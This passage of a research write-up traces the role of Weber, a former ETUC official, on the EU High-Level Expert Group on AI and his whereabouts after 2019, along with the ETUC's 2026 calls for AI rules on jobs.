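By March 2026 the ETUC was asking for AI rules in a planned Quality Jobs Act. Esther Lynch, who had joined the secretariat with Weber in 2015 and was now general secretary, said AI was "too important to be left solely to corporate decision-making". Her statement is very similar to Weber's remark about the profit motive, but unions often make this argument, so she may not have taken it from him.

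The tone on jobs had become more urgent. A note to the ETUC's *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe’s jobs* put the number of EU jobs exposed to significant change at 50 to 60 million. If 10 to 15% of them disappeared, Europe would lose between five and nine million jobs, compared with around six million after the 2008 financial crisis. The arithmetic is correct, but the note gives no basis for the 10 to 15%, so the estimate of job losses is an illustration, not a forecast.

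The Commission has also appointed two new advisory bodies, a 60-member Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum, to help enforce the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. mind's *EU* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission announced plans for a high-level expert group on AI and the labour market. Weber's group had dealt with work as one subject among many.

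### Weber after May 2019

Weber's term at the ETUC ended in May 2019, less than a year into his two-year appointment to the expert group. Whether he could keep his place depended on who held it. The Commission's call allowed for individuals sitting in a personal capacity, individuals representing an interest shared by several organisations, and organisations that nominated someone to fill their seat. If the ETUC held the seat, it could have replaced Weber once he left.

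In April 2019 the ETUC wrote of "the ETUC's participation", which suggests that the seat was its own. Weber's title on the Commission's list doesn't show whether he represented the ETUC, because the list gives a job or profession for every member, including independent academics. But Bruegel still introduced him as a member of the group in July 2019, when he was already a "former ETUC Confederal Secretary". This makes it somewhat more likely that the ETUC did not control the seat, but doesn't prove it, since members stayed in office until the Commission replaced them and the ETUC may not yet have chosen a successor.

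The Commission's selection files could settle the question. Only people who applied in a personal capacity had to submit a declaration of interests, so a declaration from Weber would show that he had applied as an individual. In March 2026, the researcher Manon Sebah requested all the members' declarations and records of how the Commission chose the group (*AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*). The Commission missed its deadlines but later sent several replies with attachments.

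It is also unclear whether Weber stayed until the group finished its work in July 2020. Breton said that the Commission had replaced departing members from a reserve list, choosing people of similar background where possible, but he did not name those who left. The European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* also allowed the Commission to replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row. The group had 50 members at the end, down from 52, so the Commission did not fill every vacancy.

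The Bruegel event took place on 9 July 2019, according to Bruegel's *AI, robots and platform workers* (2019). It launched a study of how digitalisation would affect European welfare states. The think tank was concerned that AI, robots and platforms were moving people out of traditional full-time jobs, a subject Weber had dealt with throughout his term. The other speakers listed in *AI, robots and platform workers* included Monika Queisser, then head of social policy at the OECD, and Michael Froman of Mastercard. There is no known record of what Weber said.

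That event is the last dated record of him. Bruegel's version of his ETUC biography describes him as a member of the CFDT but gives no new employer, and it still lists his ETUC duties in the present tense. He may have gone back to work for the CFDT, as officials on loan to a European body often do, but no known source confirms this or mentions a job outside the unions. Weber is a common surname in Alsace, so a later mention of a "T. Weber" there would count as evidence about him only if it were linked to the CFDT, the FAGE or the ETUC.
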